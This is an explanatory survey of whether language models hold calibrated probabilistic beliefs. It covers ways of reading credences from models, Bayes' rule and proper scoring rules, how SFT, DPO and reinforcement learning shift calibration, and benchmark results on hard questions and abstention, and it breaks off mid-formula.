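# Do language models hold calibrated probabilistic beliefs, and can they be taught to reason by Bayes' rule?

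## What would it mean for a language model to hold a probabilistic belief?

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. People now ask chatbots and coding assistants, which run on these networks, for forecasts, diagnoses and odds. The replies often contain a number, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 15% chance that a patient has kidney disease. If a person gave such a number, it would ordinarily express a credence, which is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number between 0 and 1. Philosophers and statisticians have long had fairly precise standards for credences. Credences should match how often things turn out true, be consistent with one another, and change with evidence as Bayes' rule requires. To apply these standards to a language model, we must first decide which number is its credence, because a model yields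 several that might count.

### From a prompt to a distribution over words

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, lay out what happens next. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that relate the tokens to one another. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits x into probabilities that sum to 1:

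$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

T is the temperature, which the user sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again. If the prompt is "Who directed *Fight Club*?", the first token drawn might be "David" and the second "Fincher".

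A language model is first trained on a very large body of text. At each position it predicts the next token, and training adjusts its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good replies (instruction tuning), human preferences between replies, or rewards. One common reward gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes this reward as standard for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A base model's output probabilities estimate which text comes next, but after post-training they also reflect which replies earned approval or reward.

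A language model's probabilities attach to tokens, whereas a credence attaches to a proposition. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences in the full psychological sense, meaning internal states that help to cause behaviour, but in 2024 they judged the evidence inconclusive. A more modest test is whether attributing a belief to a model predicts what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take this approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looking for a single hidden number behind many different outputs. Both approaches require a way to get a number out of the model.

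### Five ways to read a credence

**Token probabilities** come directly from the output layer. For a multiple-choice question, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer begins and divide each by their sum. Keeling and Street discuss why this method is harder to apply to yes-or-no questions. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so their probabilities belong in the total. Irrelevant tokens can be discarded, but some probability goes to "probably" and "perhaps", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. For longer answers, the probability of the sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give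 about 0.000014. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, which here is 0.8.

The measured probability also depends heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five small open models had given on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text before each answer. The mean token probability of the answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. With a chain of thought, it also matters when the probability is measured. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token does not measure the probability of the answer that follows the reasoning. Damani and colleagues found that answer probabilities measured after the reasoning are inflated, since by then the model has usually settled on an answer.

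**Frequencies over repeated samples** avoid some of these problems. One asks the same question many times and counts the answers. If 95 of 100 replies name Fincher, the estimated credence is about 0.95. Differently worded replies with the same meaning can be grouped together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a sampling-based measure of this kind for open-ended answers. The weakness is that the frequencies depend on sampling settings the user chooses. Almost every sample is the same when the temperature is near zero or the program draws only from the few most likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 without this truncation, because sampling is then closest to the distribution the model learned. They add that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should track a credence even at these settings.

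**Verbalized probabilities** are those a model writes out when asked how sure it is. They can be collected for almost any question without access to the model's internals. The model samples them as it does any other text, so a second run may give a different figure. Terranova and colleagues noticed a bias toward multiples of five, and some confidences below 25% on four-option questions, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A model could also produce well-calibrated figures by imitating how a careful person talks.

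**Choices and bets** as measures of belief rest on the idea that belief shows itself in action. Smolin and Wilder give models the same case under differently framed decisions: act if the probability exceeds 33%, act given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at 2:1 odds. For someone who maximizes expected payoff, all three have the same threshold of one third. But choices depend on preferences as well as beliefs. A model that states 60% and then refuses the 2:1 bet may hold a lower credence than it states, or it may be averse to gambling. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, stress that an observer does not know a model's utility function (the value it places on each outcome) and has no credible way to reward it for honesty. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model's stated probabilities of choosing among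 options differed from those its choices implied.

**Probes** read the network's internal activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues train one to predict whether the model's answer is right. Researchers need examples with known outcomes to set the weights. These labels bring in outside information, as Yamin and colleagues note, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but not that the model uses it as a belief. Keeling and Street argue that a probe would also succeed if it picked up a model's desires, provided the model tended to desire things that were true.

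These readings are produced in different ways, so they need not agree, and on the same questions they often don't. Terranova and colleagues compared token probabilities, frequencies over ten samples, verbalized percentages and verbal hedges in 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best and verbalized percentages worst. Instruction tuning improved the match for verbalized confidence but worsened it for token probabilities and sample frequencies. On open-ended questions the ranking changed, and verbal hedges did somewhat better than token probabilities. Anyone who claims that a model is overconfident therefore needs to say which reading they used.

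### Calibration, coherence and updating

A forecaster's credences are calibrated if, of the claims given 70%, about 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. This standard applies to a collection of claims, and it is easy to meet. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who states 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet. A better forecaster, also calibrated, states 0.9 on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 0.1 on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. Researchers often measure how well forecasts separate true cases from false ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case received a higher number than a randomly chosen false one.

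A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible things is true equals the sum of their separate credences. It follows that P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The classic argument for coherence uses bets. It assumes that someone with credence q in a statement regards q as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with credence 0.6 in one outcome and 0.5 in the only alternative. The agent buys both tickets for a total of 1.1, and exactly one of them pays 1, so the agent loses 0.1 whatever happens. If the prices had added up to 0.9, the agent would have lost 0.1 by selling both tickets. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey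 raised the idea only in passing in "Truth and Probability" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*), and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937.

Neither coherence nor calibration guarantees the other. Someone who gives 0.99 to A and 0.01 to not-A on many questions is coherent, but poorly calibrated if A turns out false half the time. An agent who gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A is incoherent, but can look calibrated in a large enough pool of claims. Suppose 40 of its 100 not-A claims at 0.5 are true, as are 60 of 100 unrelated claims at 0.5. In total, 100 of the 200 claims are true, which matches the stated probability, but a bookmaker can still guarantee a profit by selling the agent bets on both A and not-A.

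Updating concerns change over time. The credence before the evidence is the prior, P(H). The likelihoods are the probabilities of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Suppose a doctor has credence 0.2 that a patient has an infection, and a test comes out positive for 90% of infected people and 30% of uninfected people. Before the test, the probability that the patient is infected and will test positive is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that the patient is uninfected and will test positive is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the test is positive, the posterior probability of infection is therefore 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. Among 100 such patients, we would expect 42 positive tests, 18 of them from infected people. The positive result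 more than doubles the doctor's credence, but infection is still less likely than not. A doctor who answered 0.9 would have mistaken the likelihood for the posterior, and one who stayed at 0.2 would have ignored the test, even though the second doctor's credences would be coherent at each moment.

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. If a second test, independent of the first given the patient's true condition, is also positive, the same calculation raises the probability from 0.43 to about 0.69. When the prior and the likelihoods are fixed in advance, as they are here, the correct posterior can be calculated. Experimenters can use it as an exact Bayesian reference and measure how far a model's answer is from it.

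### Scores and distances

Each standard needs a number to report. For calibration the usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts N answers into bins B by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

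If a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and 45 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.15. If it gives another 40 with confidence 0.6 and 24 are right, the gap there is zero. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Terranova and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.11 for token probabilities under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the model also had to hedge in words. ECE has the same weakness as calibration itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can push ECE toward zero by always stating its overall accuracy, and that the value depends on the choice of bins.

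A proper scoring rule is harder to game. It gives a penalty S(q, a) to a reported probability q once the outcome a (1 for true, 0 for false) is known, and it is proper if nobody can expect to do better than by reporting the true probability p:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(p,a)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(q,a)\quad\text{for every } q$$

The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − a)², averaged over all predictions. Its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. Plain distance, |q − a|, is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. If p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so forecasters do better by exaggerating. The logarithmic score, which is −ln q when the statement is true and −ln(1 − q) when it is false, is also proper and penalizes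 confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

The two rain forecasters show why the choice of measure matters. Both have an ECE of zero, but the one who always states 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.21, while the one who separates wet days from dry scores 0.09.

When there is an exact reference to compare with, one can skip the outcomes and compare distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a model's distribution Q from a reference distribution P is

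$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,\ln\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}$$

where θ runs over the hypotheses. It is zero when the two are equal. In the infection example, an answer of 0.5 in place of 0.43 gives a divergence of about 0.01, no update at all gives 0.13, and an answer of 0.9 gives 0.68. The order of P and Q matters. With the reference in front, a model pays heavily for nearly ruling out a hypothesis that the evidence still supports, and Filbry and colleagues choose this order for that reason. A credence of exactly zero in such a hypothesis would make the divergence infinite, so they raise very small values to one in a million first.

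### The authority of Bayes' rule and its limits

One argument for updating by Bayes' rule, for humans or machines, extends the Dutch book across time. In an example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), bettor A pays 2 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if some evidence turns up. A also sells, for 50 cents, a bet on a hypothesis that is void unless the evidence turns up. If it does, A's credence in the hypothesis jumps to 0.6, higher than A's earlier conditional credence, and A pays 60 cents to buy back the same bet. A loses 2 cents whether or not the evidence turns up. The theorems behind such examples show that, in certain circumstances, only following Bayes' rule protects against a sure loss. They rest on substantial assumptions about which evidence might arrive, as J. Dmitri Gallow argues in a 2019 article (abstract on PhilArchive).

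Bets are an odd foundation for a theory of belief, because a person may be very confident and still hate gambling, and because losing money is a practical fault, not necessarily a fault in the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses both objections and describes an alternative argument from accuracy. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. For example, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A have a total squared error of 0.41 if A is true and 0.61 if A is false. Changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces those totals to 0.405 and 0.605. Philosophers have also extended this argument to updating. It seems better suited to language models than the betting argument, because they have no money to bet.

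Neither argument determines which prior to start from. A doctor who starts at 0.2 and updates correctly on the positive test will reach 0.43, even if only 2% of the doctor's patients are infected and a prior of 0.02 would have given about 0.06. A language model could likewise update perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to, and this dispute is unresolved.

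Bayes' rule also doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider. It only redistributes credence among those already listed, so if the true hypothesis is missing, its share goes to the others. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity, his new theory, accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His confidence in the theory rightly rose, although he had no new evidence to update on. The same gap appears when Filbry and colleagues have models play Twenty Questions with no fixed list of animals. The model cannot assign a credence to every animal, so it keeps a short list and revises it each round, which the researchers acknowledge is a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

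## Why does learning to predict text produce calibrated probabilities, and what does later training do to them?

Developers train a base model only to predict text, but when a prompt ends with a multiple-choice question, the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D often match how often those options are right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described this in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also showed models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. This measure, called P(True), was better calibrated when the prompt included several worked examples. In the calibration plots for multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, confidence and accuracy nearly agree for the pretrained model but diverge after reinforcement learning.

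### The argument from the training loss

At each position in a text, the training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score applied to a whole vocabulary and therefore a proper scoring rule. Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration, because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. But an imperfect model can still be calibrated, provided that no simple correction of its confidence would lower the loss.

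Suppose that when a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to its leading answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower 0.7 to 0.6 on all such questions and scale up the probabilities of the other answers by a third. Its loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the leading answer is right, and fall by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, on the rest. On average, the loss would fall by about 0.023 per question. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so it should already have made a correction this simple.

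Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a compact version. Let A be the set of all texts to which a model p̂ gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probabilities of those texts by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is again 1. The slope of the loss L at s = 1 is then

$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

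where p(A) is the share of real text that falls in A. If the model gives A a total probability of 0.5 and only 40% of real text belongs there, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. At a minimum the slope is zero and the two totals agree. This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold.

### From tokens to meanings

The training loss scores tokens, not meanings, so free-text answers need a further argument. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple supply one in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They define a function B that assigns every reply to a class, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings, which they estimate from 50 samples at temperature 1. The share of the largest class is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean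 Paris, it is 0.7. Write π(k) for the probability that the model's reply to question x falls in class k, k* for the leading class, and y for the true answer. The model is semantically calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{B_x(y)=k^*\}-\pi(k^*)\;\big|\;\pi(k^*)\bigr]=0$$

In words, among the questions with semantic confidence 0.7, the leading answer is right 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when no correction from a certain family would lower the loss. Each correction raises or lowers the probability of every string in the leading class by an amount that depends only on the semantic confidence. For example, a correction might lower a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 wherever it occurs. The equivalence holds for any function B, and an approximate version covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

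Applying this theorem to real models is a conjecture, because it assumes that during pretraining the model has already learned every correction that is easy for it to learn. Earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues partially supports this assumption by showing that if small networks can express a set of corrections, then those corrections cannot improve the best network of a somewhat larger size.

The remaining question is when a correction is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris replies less likely overall, it must adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the phrasing is fixed. This requires a running estimate of how likely it is to end up with a Paris reply. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities from such estimates, but not that training would find that circuit.

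The argument implies that a base model should be semantically calibrated wherever it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This condition does not depend on whether those answers are correct, so researchers can test it without an answer key. The questions must also resemble the training text, so the researchers would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The argument does not cover the whole distribution over answers, because the family of corrections would then be too large to learn.

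### Tests on base models

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained maths problems (GSM8K at school level, OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition level) and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). The researchers prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the maths problems, a chain of thought.

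Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no visible difference to calibration, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies, including one by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions can improve with size.

With a chain of thought, the same base models became underconfident on maths. Suppose that 30 of 50 sampled solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The semantic confidence is 0.6, which matches the chance that a single solution is right. But if the same thing happens on most problems, the most common answer is almost always right, so 0.6 understates its accuracy. The underconfidence fits the theory, since a model usually can't tell what answer a long calculation will give before doing it.

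Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition more directly by training LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to output a model's own distribution of final answers straight from a GSM8K question. They trained an adapter for each combination of five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. Where the adapter succeeded, the model was well calibrated. The adapters failed on chains of thought and on full-sentence answers from the smallest model, and calibration was also poor in those cases. The test was small, with only fifteen combinations on one dataset.

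Another limit of base models' calibration is that it may not extend from short answers to essays. A model is *entropy calibrated* if its uncertainty over the text it generates matches its loss on human text, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines this property in models of up to 70 billion parameters. A model's uncertainty per token grows as it writes, because an unusual token puts it in an unfamiliar context, where further unusual tokens become more likely.

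A model's confidence can also depend on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrases of one question can produce very different distributions of answers. For the same number of samples, sampling across paraphrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than repeating one wording. A model can be calibrated on average over many questions even if its confidence on each one varies with the phrasing. This makes it hard to treat that confidence as the model's degree of belief in a particular proposition.

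The probabilities a base model writes out can be much less calibrated than those it assigns to tokens. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the models judged each option in turn, ECE averaged 0.10 for P(True) and 0.39 for written percentages. The loss argument doesn't imply that written percentages should be calibrated, because pretraining compares a written "80%" with the text a person wrote, not with how often the model is right.

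### How rewards sharpen the distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise average reward instead of minimising cross-entropy. Suppose that on some kind of question one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and that a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that samples the two answers in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives the first answer gets 0.60, so the training favours giving that answer every time, although it is right only 60% of the time. Under the cross-entropy, giving the second answer a probability of zero would make the loss infinite whenever that answer turned up.

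Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on human preferences, has a similar effect by another route. It uses pairs of replies, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^{+})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+})}{\pi(y^{-})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-})}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref the model it started from, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss depends only on how far training has moved the two replies apart, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. Nothing in it ties the probability of a reply to how often such replies are true.

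Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models built from it, one given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one given SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT trains a model to imitate example replies using the cross-entropy loss. The DPO model was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. Many of the other post-trained models in the tests were overconfident, though with a chain of thought they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder maths problems. The theory gives conditions under which calibration should appear. It gives no reason to expect calibration once training stops using the cross-entropy loss or the model reasons before answering, and it does not predict whether the result will be overconfidence or underconfidence.

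### Evidence from each stage of post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check decides whether an answer earns the reward. At each stage they asked the model 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column below shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

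| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost fourteen times as common, the result Huang and colleagues emphasize, but confident right answers also became almost four times as common, so the chance that a confident answer is wrong roughly tripled. The geometric mean of the token probabilities also exaggerates the model's confidence in the whole answer. Three tokens with a geometric mean of 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.86, so even a calibrated model could be wrong on more than 5% of these answers. The paper's counts for the same model also differ between tables (one Mistral model has 1,366 confident errors in one and 1,630 in another), so the direction of the trend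 is more reliable than its size.

In this lineage, SFT already doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong. This seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, where the SFT model stayed fairly well calibrated, but one study measured token probabilities and the other measured frequencies of meanings. The training data may also matter, because cross-entropy pulls a model toward the frequencies in its training text, and example replies contain little hesitation when their authors know the answers. A model that imitates these replies may learn to answer questions about obscure people with the same assurance.

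An experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, supports this reading. They trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on data from the same seven tasks they would test. One copy was trained with SFT, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and strengthens the better ones. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, so training with cross-entropy can repair calibration that reinforcement learning has damaged when the examples match the test. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, to 0.135 and 0.117 respectively, partly because accuracy rose, and only DPO lowered AUROC, to 0.785. These results are milder than the abstract's statement that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability".

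*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did but left models overconfident, while SFT calibrated them much better, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. The paper suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't correct this overconfidence because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. In reasoning sampled from the starting models, the token that gave the final decision almost always had a high probability, so there were hardly any uncertain decisions to strengthen.

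Reinforcement learning can also affect confidence differently before and after the reasoning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen2.5 model on the same maths problems, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. They measured confidence before and after the chain of thought by how concentrated the token probabilities were. The original model's confidence before reasoning predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. After reinforcement learning, that AUROC was 0.32, which means the model tended to start out more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

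The result reversed once the reasoning was complete. Voting among only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. These tests measure how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not whether it matches how often answers are correct, and they come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Still, they show that reinforcement learning can destroy one confidence signal while leaving another useful.

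### Confidence in a model's own answers

A chat assistant differs from its base model in both its training and its input format, which uses a template to mark which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing instruction-tuned models with and without the template. Average ECE on MMLU, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, was 0.06 for the six base models, 0.19 for their instruction-tuned versions without the template and 0.22 with it, so most of the increase came from training. The effect of training varied widely between models. Without the template, ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 in the largest Llama model, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma.

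They then placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. The model was more confident when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, by 0.16 on average for P(True), 0.18 for written percentages and 0.27 for verbal ratings such as "very high". A reasoner judging the answer on its merits would be equally confident both times. Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced ECE without retraining. That improvement is weaker evidence than the gap in confidence, because the researchers asked about all four options for every question. Three of the four were wrong, so almost anything that made an overconfident model less confident would have reduced ECE.

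Nearly all this evidence comes from models whose base versions researchers can download. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Developers have not repeated the comparison that OpenAI published for GPT-4.

### Calibration, false statements and "I don't know"

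A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. If a base model has no information about a person's birthday, its best prediction is a probability of about 1/365 for each date. Those probabilities are calibrated, but if the model has to name a date, it will almost certainly name a wrong one, and the sentence it writes won't show how low the probability was.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing generation with classification. Mix true statements with an equal number of random errors, and try to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier, if one counts a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

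$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err_class is the classifier's error rate, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between p̂(A) and p(A) from the loss argument. For birthdays that never appear in the training data, the classifier does little better than guessing, so err_class is near one half. There are hundreds of wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also small, nearly everything the model asserts about those birthdays is false.

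A calibrated base model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the total probability of things not yet seen. A model that reproduces the statistics of its training text will also make statements about those unseen cases, with nothing to base them on.

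The bound contains δ, so a model can avoid errors by giving up this form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, and it is miscalibrated only because it produces "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. Calibration here concerns how often a model writes a kind of text rather than how likely it takes an answer to be true, so the theorem does not show that honest abstention conflicts with calibrated credences. As Kalai and colleagues note, the theorem applies to base models.

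To explain why assistants still guess after post-training, they turn to how developers grade them. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with a chance p above zero has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade in this way. They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Answering then has an expected score of

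$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9.

This argument is about incentives, and the paper reports no experiment in which changing the grading changed a model. It also doesn't show how well a model would do if its training rewarded abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving "I don't know" a separate reward during reinforcement learning on maths problems. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models, and the size of the reward controlled the trade-off.

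Abstention at one threshold gives only coarse information about a model's credences. A model could decline every question on which its chance of being right is below one half and still write "99%" beside answers that are right 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing the same model at many stated thresholds to see whether it abstains correctly at each. Damani and colleagues instead include a proper score for the stated probability in the reward.

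## How well calibrated are current models about facts and future events?

Most of the experiments on post-training used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Public evidence about the leading models comes mainly from benchmarks and forecasting tournaments. In one factual benchmark, models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Another records whether the model declines to answer. The tournaments score models' probabilities against later events.

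### Stated confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and reports their calibration error. Each model states its confidence in every answer, and the evaluators group the answers by confidence, as they would for ECE. To give large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight, they square each group's gap before averaging, then take the square root.

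When the benchmark first appeared, models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points. By autumn 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right, with an error of 39 points. Much of the drop in calibration error could have come from higher accuracy, without any change in how models state confidence. For example, a model that states 95% confidence in every answer has an error of 90 points when 5% of its answers are right, and 45 points when half are.

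Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. The second and third models on the leaderboard got 46.50% and 46.44% right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than this error, so the second model's average confidence was at most 67%. The third model would have had the same 51-point error if it had stated 97% confidence in every answer. In a February 2026 table in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and an error of 50 points, and GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 31.6% and an error of 49 points.

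These errors probably overstate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions. The organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it. Even a model calibrated on expert questions in general would look overconfident on a set selected for its mistakes. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not used in the selection, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones. The answer key may also contain errors, which can make confident right answers look like confident mistakes. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

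### Guessing and abstaining

Models still fail many questions because they lack the facts. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions on HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. The firm's own benchmark, AA-Omniscience, tests what models do when they don't know a fact.

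Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The main measure of guessing, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

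$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

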